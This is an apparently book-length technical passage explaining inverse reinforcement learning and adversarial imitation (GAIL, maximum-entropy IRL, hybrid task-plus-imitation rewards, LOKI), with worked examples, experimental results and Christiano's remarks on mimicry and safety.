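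To solve the game, Syed and Schapire start with equal feature weights and find the best policy for them. They then reduce each feature's weight according to how well the policy did on it compared with the demonstrator, so features on which the policy lagged count for relatively more in the next round. After the last round, the learner picks one of the policies at random for each episode. The bound on the number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for Abbeel and Ng. Going from 10 to 1,000 features multiplies Syed and Schapire's bound by 3 and Abbeel and Ng's by 300.

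Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm in a driving simulation with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and left the road 8 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced this behaviour. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed, avoided collisions and stayed on the road. It produced the same results without any demonstrations, so the good driving came from the features rather than the demonstrator.

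Syed and Schapire's learner matched the speed of a fast demonstrator and had 0.5 collisions per second, compared with the demonstrator's 1.1. The demonstrator already drove at top speed and never left the road, so no policy could beat it on every feature. The theory therefore guaranteed that the learner would do no worse, but not that it would have fewer collisions.

A designer who assigns signs also decides what the demonstrator ought to want. The slow driver in the experiment was trying to hit cars, so the safe policy fails by that driver's standard, though few people would object to the policy.

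### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Many different mixtures of behaviour can have the same feature totals. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly over paths. This avoids favouring some paths over others without support from the demonstrations.

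To find it, they maximise −Σ P(path) · ln P(path), subject to the probabilities summing to 1 and the average feature totals matching the demonstrator's. Adding a multiplier θᵢ for each feature constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z,

where the reward is the sum of θᵢ times the path's total for feature i, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times more likely. The demonstrator usually takes good paths but sometimes takes worse ones, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones.

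Fitting the weights is straightforward when actions have predictable results. Training raises a feature's weight when the demonstrations contain more of that feature than the model predicts, and lowers it when they contain less. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. At the optimum, the model's feature totals match the demonstrator's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too.

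Because a real map has too many paths to list, Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination, adding up exp(reward) over all the ways to continue from each road segment. These sums give the probability of each turn, and a forward pass then computes how often the model visits each segment.

When actions have uncertain results, the 2008 method uses an approximation that can overestimate a demonstrator's preference for risk. Suppose a safe action always earns 2, and a risky one earns 0 or 4 with equal probability. Both average 2, but the approximation weights each action by the average of exp(reward), which is about 7.4 for the safe action and 27.8 for the risky one. The model therefore predicts that the demonstrator will choose the risky action nearly four times as often as the safe one. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning corrects this by averaging the reward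 over chance outcomes before taking the exponential, which makes the two actions equally likely. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the field's most popular formulation at the time.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The map had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. The method learned one set of weights for these features from trips to many destinations. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route on average, compared with 72.4% for a planner that looked for the fastest route.

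The Google Maps study applied related methods to a road network with 200 million states. With its learned rewards, the recommended route exactly matched the one driven on about 50% of car trips, up from about 43% with a hand-designed planner. These are good results for predicting what drivers do. They can't show that the recommended routes are better than the drivers' own, because both studies score routes by their agreement with the people who supplied the data.

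### Soft and greedy planning

The distinction between predicting drivers and improving on them is clearest at the fork. The noisy demonstrator takes A 7 times in 10, and the model makes the ratio of the two probabilities equal to exp(reward of A − reward of B). The inferred reward gap is therefore

ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

The learner can use this reward to follow either a soft policy or a greedy one. A soft policy chooses each route with the probability the model gives it, so it takes A 70% of the time and returns 8.8 on average, the same as the demonstrator. A greedy policy always takes the route with the higher reward and returns 10.

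Both policies use the same demonstrations and the same inferred reward. The extra 1.2 points come from treating the trips by route B as errors, which the greedy policy leaves out and the soft policy reproduces. If we assumed that every trip was optimal, as in Ng and Russell's original setting, the trips by B would imply that the two routes were equally good. The inferred gap would then be zero, and a greedy planner could choose either route.

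The inferred gap is 0.85, while the true gap is 4 points. The inferred gap depends on how consistently the demonstrator chooses, so a driver with the same true rewards who took A 99 times in 100 would produce a gap of about 4.6. The greedy policy at the fork depends only on the sign of the gap.

A clone that always takes its most probable action also returns 10 here, so a single choice doesn't show what the inferred reward adds. The two methods can differ when there are several choices. Suppose a right turn leads to one route with an inferred reward of 1, and a left turn leads to a second fork with two routes, each with a reward of 0.5. The model gives the right-hand route a probability of 45% and each left-hand route 27%. Left is the more common first turn, at 55%, because it leads to two routes. The clone therefore turns left and gets 0.5, while a greedy planner compares whole routes, turns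 right and gets 1.

Route planners often combine the two approaches. In an earlier abstract with the same title, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey note that the most likely path under the model is also the lowest-cost path, and they use the model to recommend routes that include some of taxi drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic. The Google Maps system is trained with a method that allows for noisy choices, but it also searches for the highest-reward path when it answers a request.

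Allowing for noise during training takes more computation, because the model has to consider many paths instead of only the best one. The Google Maps study therefore introduced a method that plans softly for a set number of steps and greedily for the rest of the route. In tests on a smaller set of cities with a simple linear reward, training with greedy planning alone matched 42.4% of car routes exactly, compared with 45.2% for soft planning. Most of that advantage disappeared with a more detailed reward that also learned a value for each road, where greedy planning matched 48.5% and soft planning 49.2%.

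Greedy planning improves on the demonstrator only if the demonstrator's more frequent choices are the better ones. For the mistaken driver, the inferred gap is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. The greedy policy therefore always takes B and does worse than the driver, as the greedy clone did.

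## The case for adversarial imitation

Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward and then trains a policy on it. Ho and Ermon questioned whether the first step is necessary. Researchers often want only a policy that behaves like the demonstrator, and many judge an inferred reward by the policy it leads to. Inferring the reward can also take a lot of computation. Ho and Ermon therefore worked out which policy the two steps produce together and looked for a way to train it directly.

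### What the two steps produce together

They analysed maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a penalty on the reward. Without the penalty, the method would overfit a small set of recordings, because it can choose any reward for each state-action pair. In what follows, ρ_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, ρ is the learner's, ψ(r) is the penalty, which must be a convex function, and H(π) is the entropy of the learner's policy.

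By the return identity, the demonstrator's advantage over the learner under a reward r is the sum of (ρ_E − ρ) · r over all state-action pairs. Both steps then work on a single score:

score = Σ (ρ_E(s, a) − ρ(s, a)) · r(s, a) − ψ(r) − H(π).

The first step chooses the reward that maximises this score, allowing for the policy's best response. The second step finds that response, which is the policy that minimises the score, or equivalently maximises return plus entropy.

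Ho and Ermon proved that the order of the two choices doesn't matter. Mixing two occupancy measures gives another valid one, and the score is convex in ρ and concave in r, so a standard minimax theorem applies. We can therefore fix the policy first and ask which reward is worst for it. The answer depends only on the difference between the two occupancy measures:

d(ρ_E − ρ) = maximum over r of [Σ (ρ_E − ρ) · r − ψ(r)].

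For a fixed r, the expression in brackets is linear in the difference, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. So d is a convex measure of how far the learner is from the demonstrator, and the two steps together produce the policy that minimises

d(ρ_E − ρ) − H(π).

The learner no longer has to find the reward first. Each choice of penalty gives a different distance d, and so a different imitation algorithm.

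Without a penalty, the two occupancy measures must be identical. Suppose a learner at the fork takes route A with probability p, while the noisy demonstrator takes it 7 times in 10. The demonstrator's advantage is (0.7 − p) times the reward of A minus the reward of B. Raising the reward of A can make this advantage arbitrarily large if p is below 0.7, as can raising the reward of B if p is above 0.7. The distance is therefore finite only when p = 0.7.

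This result applies to a soft policy, not a greedy one. A method that skips learning the reward therefore can't use it to plan greedily.

### Differences that a restricted reward class cannot see

Exact matching is impractical in a large environment because the recordings contain only a tiny share of the possible state-action pairs, and a learner that matched them exactly could never visit any others. One solution is to limit the rewards to a class, such as weighted sums of known features. The penalty in the formula is then zero for rewards in the class and infinite for the rest, and d is the demonstrator's largest advantage under any reward in the class.

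The learner can then differ from the demonstrator in any way that the class cannot express. Suppose the only feature at the fork records whether the driver reaches the destination. Both routes lead there, so every policy matches the demonstrator perfectly. The entropy term then favours the policy that takes each route half the time, which has a return of 8. This is 0.8 less than the noisy driver's return and 1.2 more than the mistaken driver's, but neither difference is due to the demonstrations.

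A one-sided class of rewards allows a learner to deliberately improve on the demonstrator. If every reward in the class values A at least as highly as B, none of them penalises the learner for always taking A. This is how a learner can beat the demonstrator in Syed and Schapire's game. If the class also includes the negative of every reward, as Abbeel and Ng's does, the learner is penalised for any difference from the demonstrator that the class can represent. The class of all rewards can represent every difference, so only an exact copy of the demonstrator has a distance of zero.

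In *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) used restricted classes of reward functions to train neural network policies without solving a full reinforcement learning problem in each round. Their method alternates between finding the reward function under which the demonstrator most outperforms the learner and slightly improving the learner's policy under that function. In one test, the learner was trained on human demonstrations of three driving styles in a highway simulator, and it reproduced the general styles but not always the details. In evasive driving, the human averaged 149.5 km/h and the learner 110.4 km/h. In tailgating, the human averaged 115.3 km/h and the learner 97.6 km/h. Ho and colleagues suggested that a class able to distinguish any two patterns of behaviour would make exact imitation possible.

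### The GAIL algorithm

GAIL uses such a class. Its penalty allows any reward function that is positive everywhere, but becomes large if the demonstrator's own state-action pairs receive rewards close to zero. With this penalty, the distance d becomes the best score that a classifier can achieve when it tries to tell the demonstrator's pairs from the learner's:

d = maximum over D of [Σ ρ_E · ln D + Σ ρ · ln(1 − D)].

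Here D(s, a) is the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator. Setting the derivative to zero for each pair gives ρ_E/D = ρ/(1 − D), so the best possible discriminator is

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ(s, a)).

If the learner visits a pair as often as the demonstrator does, D is 1/2. Putting this formula back into d gives, apart from a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS = Σ ρ_E · ln(ρ_E/m) + Σ ρ · ln(ρ/m), where m = (ρ_E + ρ)/2.

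Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy π by minimising JS − λH(π). JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and the demonstrator's occupancy measures, which describe how often each visits every state-action pair. It is the sum of the KL divergences from each measure to their average (many texts divide this sum by two), and it is zero only when the two measures are identical. H(π) is the policy's entropy, and λ sets its weight.

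In practice, the algorithm approximates this with two neural networks:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly so that it better separates these pairs from the demonstrator's.
3. Adjust the policy slightly by reinforcement learning, with −ln(1 − D) as the reward for each pair.
4. Return to step 1.

For step 3, Ho and Ermon used Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The limit matters because the reward is reliable only near the current policy. If a learner at the fork takes A half the time, the discriminator rewards A more than B. Fully training the policy on that reward would make it always take A, and the next discriminator would then reward B much more than A.

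The original paper uses the opposite convention, in which D is the probability that a pair came from the learner and the policy minimises a cost of ln D. Replacing D with 1 − D and reversing the sign turns that cost into the reward −ln(1 − D) used here.

### The ceiling in numbers

Another common imitation reward is the log ratio, ln D − ln(1 − D). With the best possible discriminator, it equals ln(ρ_E/ρ), so it is positive for pairs the demonstrator visits more often than the learner and negative for pairs the learner visits more often. The table shows this reward for four learners that imitate the noisy demonstrator, each with a fully trained discriminator.

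| Learner's share of trips by A | Return | Reward for A | Reward for B | Average imitation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0 | 0.34 | −0.51 | −0.09 |
| 70% | 8.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 9.6 | −0.25 | 1.10 | −0.12 |
| 100% | 10.0 | −0.36 | unlimited | −0.36 |

The learner that always takes A has the best return but the worst imitation reward. The demonstrator takes A with probability 0.7 and the learner takes it with probability 1, so D(A) = 0.7/1.7 = 0.41 and the reward is ln 0.7 = −0.36, whereas a perfect copy gets 0. The reward for B is unlimited in theory because the learner never takes B, and even a large finite reward would pull the policy back towards B.

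The average log-ratio reward is Σ ρ · ln(ρ_E/ρ), which is the negative of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of difference between distributions. It is at most zero, and reaches zero only when the learner matches the demonstrator. At the fork, GAIL's own reward is also highest when the learner matches the demonstrator. A perfect copy averages ln 2, or 0.69, while a learner that always takes A averages 0.53.

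The Jensen-Shannon divergence can even be lower for a worse policy than for a better one. A learner that takes A 4 times in 10 returns only 7.6, but its divergence from the noisy demonstrator is 0.09, compared with 0.23 for a learner that always takes A. The log-ratio penalty for driving well is larger when the demonstrator drives worse. With the mistaken demonstrator, who takes A 2 times in 10, always taking A would earn a log-ratio reward of −1.61.

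A positive entropy weight moves the optimum slightly towards a 50:50 split. This would lower the return of the noisy driver's imitator but raise that of the mistaken driver's imitator, so it doesn't reliably help the learner beat the demonstrator.

When the learner matches the demonstrator, the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and the imitation reward is the same for every action. *f-IRL* (2020) concludes from this that GAIL and similar methods do not recover a reward function, so they lose the main advantage of inverse reinforcement learning. AIRL, a related method that uses the log-ratio reward, is designed to recover a transferable reward as well as imitate the demonstrator.

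### Why adversarial imitation can still beat cloning

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) point out in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* that behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation both reproduce the demonstrator at their optimum, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible policy. Any advantage of adversarial imitation must therefore arise before the learner reaches that optimum.

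Unlike cloning, adversarial imitation also tries to make the learner visit each state as often as the demonstrator did. On the mountain road, an adversarial learner that slips onto the verge during training gets a low reward, because the demonstrator never drove there. Reinforcement learning then favours actions that avoid the verge or lead back to the road. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared several objectives on simulated control tasks and concluded that matching the states contributes most to adversarial imitation's advantage over cloning.

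### Choosing the imitation reward

At the fork, every trip involves one decision, so the choice of imitation reward does not change the best policy. The choice can matter a great deal when the learner's actions affect how long the episode lasts. The table compares the two rewards above with a third common choice, ln D.

| D | −ln(1 − D) | ln D | ln D − ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
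| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |

The first reward is never negative, so the learner gains by making the episode longer. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a demonstrator who moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, and a second policy that goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal.

Suppose the discriminator has learned to tell these two policies apart. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of each policy's actions, so D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's actions and a quarter of the other policy's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The step back earns 0. Without discounting, the learner gets more imitation reward for taking the loop (0.69 + 0 + 0.69 + 1.10 = 2.48) than for going directly to the goal (0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79).

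The reward ln D has the opposite problem. It is never positive, so a learner can limit its total penalty by ending the episode, for example by falling over. The log ratio can be positive or negative, but an untrained policy is easy to distinguish from the demonstrator, so most of its rewards early in training are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues found that learners often respond by ending episodes early instead of improving.

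These problems arise because standard implementations give a reward of zero for everything after an episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues treat the end of the episode as a state that the learner stays in, and use the discriminator to learn a reward for that state too. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, using 600 demonstrations from people wearing virtual reality headsets. A learner with the reward −ln(1 − D) and no correction failed completely, while the corrected method quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators.

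Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a language model to propose new formulas for turning the discriminator's output into a reward. They trained a policy with each formula and kept the formulas whose policies behaved most like the demonstrator. The resulting method makes imitation more stable, and it outperformed GAIL and several other hand-designed methods on tasks outside the search. Because the search selected for similarity to the demonstrator, the method gives no reason to expect a policy that beats the demonstrator.

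### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure run. The demonstrator for each task was a policy, not a human, that TRPO had trained on the task's true reward, which the imitators could not see. Every recorded trajectory had about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average task scores for four of the tasks, with GAIL's entropy weight set to zero.

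| Task | Demonstrator's score | Recorded trajectories | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,575 | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| | | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,463 | 4 | −494 | 4,516 |
| | | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 |
| Ant | 4,228 | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| | | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 |
| Reacher | −4.09 | 4 | −10.97 | −67.23 |
| | | 18 | −4.76 | −8.25 |

GAIL had its clearest success on Humanoid, where it reached the demonstrator's level with 80 trajectories, while cloning reached only 59% of that level with 240. Cloning did better on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. With four trajectories, GAIL scored worse on this task than random actions, which average −43.21. A small entropy weight raised its score to −32.37, still well below cloning's.

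The experiments also compared GAIL with two methods that use restricted reward classes, one based on Abbeel and Ng's class and the other on Syed and Schapire's. Both did well on some tasks, including Hopper, a one-legged robot. On Ant, a four-legged robot, they scored −5,122 and −3,271 with 25 trajectories, far worse than random actions, which scored −70. This supports the argument that a reward class can be too narrow to describe the demonstrator's behaviour.

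According to Kostrikov and colleagues, Ho and Ermon kept only one step in every 20 of the recordings to make imitation more difficult. This made the comparison harder for cloning, which is competitive with GAIL when given full trajectories. The results therefore show a large advantage for GAIL when recorded data is scarce, but that advantage may shrink when the same demonstrations supply more data.

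GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. On HalfCheetah, the smallest dataset had about 200 demonstrated state-action pairs, while training used 500 rounds of 50,000 pairs from the learner's own attempts, or 25 million. Training on Humanoid used 75 million. A physical robot taking 20 actions per second would need about two weeks of continuous operation to collect 25 million pairs. Ho and Ermon acknowledged that GAIL needed about as much practice as TRPO needed to train the demonstrators from the true reward. Kostrikov and colleagues' method reuses earlier attempts and needs about a tenth as much practice on average.

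### Scores above the demonstrator's

GAIL scored higher than the demonstrator on several tasks, including Humanoid and HalfCheetah. These results are consistent with the ceiling, which applies only to a policy that matches the demonstrator exactly. A learner that really does score higher has failed to match the demonstrator in a way that happened to improve its score.

Such errors are unsurprising with limited data, imperfect networks and finite training. They can also move the task score in the opposite direction, as the Ant and Reacher results show. The imitation objective does not reward errors that raise the task score, so matching the demonstrator more closely would remove the helpful errors along with the harmful ones.

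Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. On Hopper, GAIL's best average was 44 points above the demonstrator's 3,571, but the demonstrator's scores had a standard deviation of 184. Chance variation between test episodes is a less convincing explanation for HalfCheetah, where GAIL's average with 25 trajectories was 377 points above the demonstrator's, more than three times the standard deviation of either policy's scores.

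The form of the imitation reward may also have helped GAIL on some tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy on Hopper with a discriminator that always output 0.5, so the reward was the same at every step and contained no information about the demonstrator. The policy still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the demonstrator's score, and beat behavioural cloning. A constant positive reward encourages the robot to stay upright for longer, which Hopper's true reward also favours. The same bias could have raised GAIL's scores on Humanoid, where staying upright also earns points, but the 2016 experiments did not test this.

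### Christiano on mimicry

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano interprets the inferred reward weights in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as a classifier that recognises human-like behaviour. He interprets the search for a policy that scores well under those weights as an attempt to fool the classifier. Although the algorithm uses reinforcement learning, he concludes that it "will never achieve a higher performance than the expert" and will copy every quirk that its features can measure. Apart from estimation errors, this is true of the mixture of policies that the algorithm computes automatically.

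In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano compares the classifier in his proposal to the discriminator in adversarial models that generate data. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, also on Arbital, he says that he is interested in replacing Abbeel and Ng's linear classifier with a neural network, and that he knew of no work that had tried it. GAIL makes essentially this change.

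Christiano was especially interested in learners that cannot copy the demonstrator exactly. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot do. The classifier may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. The learner then keeps trying to collect stars and scores few points, even if it could have matched the person's score in other ways. His remedy is for the person to play for a high score without collecting stars.

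Arbital's *Against mimicry* gives a more troubling example. A person stacks blocks successfully in 95% of attempts, taking about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over in the rest. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks but can fail in almost the same way as the person, so it imitates the person best by failing every time.

The imitation rewards above lead to the same result if the discriminator's input includes how long the robot takes. The person never stacks slowly, so D is 0 for a slow success. GAIL's reward for it is 0, and the log-ratio reward is minus infinity. If the robot always fails, D is 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048, which makes GAIL's reward about 0.05 and the log-ratio reward about −3. Both rewards are low, but they are still higher than those for a slow success, even though the slow success is what the person wants.

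Christiano thinks the main safety advantage of a perfect copy is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". The block-stacking robot shows why an imperfect copy cannot offer that guarantee. It also shows why people might not want the guarantee, since the robot's useful behaviour is something the person never does.

Christiano does not think imitation has to stop at human ability, because the demonstrator could be a person working with AI tools, for example one who gives high-level instructions while an AI system handles the basic movements. The learner's ceiling would then be the combined ability of the person and the tools. For learners that cannot copy their demonstrator, he falls back on having them maximise either an inferred reward for outcomes or a human rater's score for how well their actions reproduce the intended behaviour.

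## The case for adding a task reward

A learner that matches its demonstrator can do no better than the demonstrator. Adding the task reward removes this limit, if someone can specify that reward. The demonstrations are still useful because a learner that starts from scratch with ordinary reinforcement learning may never find the reward.

Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, each from four options, and gives a reward only if all ten are right. A learner that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, so it has almost nothing to learn from. A learner that copies a demonstrator with 90% accuracy on each choice succeeds in 35% of attempts. Reinforcement learning can then compare the successes with the failures and remove the remaining mistakes. On this view, demonstrations solve the problem of exploration, and the learner uses the task reward to work out when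 to depart from them.

### The hybrid reward

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills*, combined the two signals in a weighted sum:

hybrid reward = λ · imitation reward + (1 − λ) · task reward,

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 the learner ignores the task reward, and the method is GAIL. With λ = 0 it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

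The mistaken demonstrator at the fork shows what happens in between. This driver takes route A, the better one, only 2 times in 10. Suppose the imitation reward is the log ratio and the discriminator is fully trained. The hybrid reward for a route is then

λ · ln(π_E/π) + (1 − λ) · r,

where π_E is the demonstrator's probability of taking the route, π is the learner's and r is the route's task reward. If one route had a higher hybrid reward than the other, the learner would gain by taking it more often, which would lower its imitation reward. At the best policy, the two hybrid rewards are therefore equal. Setting them both to the same constant and solving for π gives

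π is proportional to π_E · exp((1 − λ)r/λ).

With λ = 0.5, the odds of A against B are (0.2/0.8) · e^(10 − 6), or about 13.6 to 1. The learner takes A 93% of the time and gets an average return of about 9.7, compared with the demonstrator's 6.8. With λ = 0.9, it takes A only 28% of the time and its average return is about 7.1. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with both task rewards divided by ten.

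| λ | Share of trips by A | Return | Share by A with rewards of 1 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 7.1 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 8.3 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 9.7 | 27% |
| 0.3 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | 39% |
| 0 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% |

The effect of λ depends on the units of the task reward, so a λ of 0.5 doesn't mean that the learner is half imitating. A value that works well on one task may do almost nothing on another.

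The best policy under the hybrid reward never has a lower return than the demonstrator. A perfect copy has the highest average imitation reward, so a policy that departs from it needs a higher return to match the copy's hybrid reward. This argument also holds for tasks with many steps, as long as the learner could represent a perfect copy and training finds the best policy. But the guarantee covers only what the task reward measures. If the scores of 10 and 6 reflect travel time but not the school on route A, the learner with λ = 0.5 still drives past the school on 93% of its trips.

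### How far the learner can depart

The same formula limits how much more often the learner can choose an option than the demonstrator did. Dividing by π_E and writing out the constant of proportionality gives

π/π_E = exp((1 − λ)r/λ) / (average of exp((1 − λ)r/λ) over the demonstrator's choices).

The numerator is largest for the option with the highest reward, r_max. The average can't be smaller than its value for the lowest reward, r_min. Hence

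π/π_E ≤ exp((1 − λ)(r_max − r_min)/λ).

At the fork, this cap is about 55 for λ = 0.5 and about 1.6 for λ = 0.9. The cap hardly matters when the demonstrator takes A 2 times in 10. If the demonstrator took A once in a million trips, the learner with λ = 0.5 would take it at most 55 times in a million, and λ would have to fall to about 0.22 before the learner took A half the time. If the demonstrator never took A, the learner would never take it at any λ above 0.

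GAIL's own reward, −ln(1 − D), is 0 for a route that the demonstrator never takes, whereas the log ratio is minus infinity. If the demonstrator always takes B, a learner using GAIL's reward with λ = 0.5 takes A about 98% of the time, because that is where the two routes' hybrid rewards are equal. With λ = 0.9 it stays on B, because B's advantage in weighted imitation reward (0.62) is larger than A's advantage in weighted task reward (0.4). Whether a hybrid learner can adopt a strategy that nobody demonstrated therefore depends on the form of the imitation reward as well as its weight.

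For longer tasks, *π*0.6* restates a similar result for a learner penalised, with weight β, for its KL divergence from a reference policy. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(advantage/β). An action's advantage is how much more return it leads to than the reference policy gets on average from the same state. At the fork, A has an advantage of 3.2 over the mistaken driver's average and B has −0.8, so the two formulas agree when β = λ/(1 − λ). Language model developers use the same kind of penalty to limit gaming of the reward.

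### Six tasks for a simulated arm

Zhu and colleagues tested the hybrid reward on a simulated robot arm with six joints and three fingers. The policy received a small camera image and the positions and speeds of the joints, and set nine joint velocities 20 times per second. A person demonstrated each task 30 times by steering the arm with a 3D motion controller, which took less than half an hour per task.

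The task rewards were sparse, changing only when the arm moved from one stage of the task to another. The arm received the reward for its current stage at every time step.

| Task | Episode length | Task reward at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 5 seconds | Reach 0.125, lift 1 |
| Stack two blocks | 25 seconds | Reach 0.125, lift 0.25, stack 1 |
| Clear two blocks from a table | 50 seconds | As for stacking, then 2 for lifting both |
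| Clear a toy car and a box | 25 seconds | Reach toy 0.125, grasp it 0.25, put it in the box 1, lift the box 2 |
| Pour "liquid" made of small spheres | 25 seconds | Grasp the mug 0.05, then 0.1 per sphere in the other container |
| Sort toy planes and cars into two boxes | 50 seconds | 1 per toy in the correct box |

The method also used the demonstrations to choose where practice began. Some episodes started from a random initial state, and the rest from a recorded state, drawn evenly from the stages of the task. The arm could therefore practise the last step of stacking before it had learned to pick up a block. This requires a simulator, which can place the arm and the objects in any recorded position.

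The discriminator received only the positions of the objects, including their positions relative to the gripper. When it also received information about the arm, it relied on irrelevant features of how the arm moved. The imitation reward was GAIL's, capped at 10. Episodes had a fixed length, so the learner could not collect more of this reward by prolonging them.

With λ = 0.5 and the same training settings throughout, the policy learned all six tasks with only occasional failures. Zhu and colleagues compared it with three baselines: GAIL alone, reinforcement learning alone (which still used the demonstrations for its starting states), and reinforcement learning that always started from random initial states. Averaged over five training runs, the hybrid method had the highest return on every task except block lifting, where reinforcement learning did about as well because the task is short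 enough for random exploration to find the reward. On the other tasks, starting from recorded states made reinforcement learning much faster, and the hybrid reward added another large gain.

The trained policies also had higher returns than the human demonstrations. Since Zhu and colleagues scored both on the same task reward, this is direct evidence of a learner beating human demonstrators. It is less clear what the learner did better. Some of its advantage may be speed, because an arm that stacks the blocks sooner earns the top reward for longer. In a 25-second episode, stacking them after 5 seconds rather than 20 earns that reward for four times as long. Zhu and colleagues based the length of each episode on the time a skilled demonstrator needed, so a slow but successful demonstration would have had little time left to collect the top reward. The demonstrators also used a controller that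 made their movements imperfect, especially when pouring.

### Where imitation got in the way, and where it helped

The block-clearing task supports the argument that a task reward helps the learner recognise when to depart from the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning alone improved faster at first, but the hybrid learner overtook it by finding a strategy that the human operators had not used. Zhu and colleagues explain that the imitation reward gave "contradictory signals" in this task, but the task reward eventually guided the policy to the better strategy.

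This fits the calculation for GAIL's reward, under which the learner can prefer an undemonstrated option if its task reward is high enough. The calculation doesn't explain why the hybrid learner did better than a learner that had the same task reward and no contradictory signals. Imitation may have helped with skills that both strategies needed, such as grasping, or it may have led the learner to states from which the new strategy was easier to find. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

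Pouring was the only task on which GAIL did better than reinforcement learning alone, though the hybrid method had the highest return. People struggled to demonstrate pouring even after extensive practice. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a movement that resembles the demonstrations is enough to complete the pour. In the other five tasks, the arm has to handle varied objects and contacts, and 30 demonstrations cover too few of the possible situations. Imitation is therefore most useful when a rough copy already earns a reward that the learner would rarely find through random practice, even if the demonstrations are poor.

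On block stacking, Zhu and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time. The policy learned to lift the block but not to stack it when they used only the task reward or only the imitation reward, let the discriminator see the whole arm, or trained the value function from images. The value function estimates future reward during training, and in the full method it received the objects' exact positions from the simulator. Removing the policy's memory or hiding the demonstrator's actions from the discriminator made little difference. Because the discriminator doesn't need those actions, the method might be able to use demonstrations from a different body, such as a human hand.

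Stacking also worked with any λ from about 0.3 to 0.7. This suggests that the method doesn't need a precisely tuned λ, but the range comes from one task and one reward scale.

Zhu and colleagues ran two of the policies on a real arm without further training on it. The lifting policy succeeded in 16 of 25 trials (64%), up from 12 of 25 before they retrained it in simulation with randomly delayed actions. The stacking policy succeeded in 7 of 20 (35%), although it lifted the block in 16. The real blocks were soft foam and bounced unpredictably, unlike the rigid blocks in the simulator. The comparison with human operators applies only to the simulation.

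### Switching from imitation to reinforcement learning

A fixed λ keeps pulling the learner towards the demonstrator even when the demonstrations no longer help. At the fork with λ = 0.5, the learner still takes the worse route on 7% of its trips. An alternative is to imitate first and then train on the task reward alone.

Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018) proposed such a method, called LOKI, in *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement*. LOKI imitates for a random number of rounds, drawn from a set range, and then switches to a policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy in the direction that most increases its estimated return.

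LOKI chooses K at random because the theory of interactive imitation guarantees good performance on average over the rounds, but any particular round may produce a bad policy. A fixed stopping point could select one of these bad policies. The expected performance of a randomly chosen round is the average over the rounds, so the guarantee applies to it. LOKI gives later rounds a higher probability because their policies tend to be better. In the experiments, the last possible round was about eight times as likely as the first.

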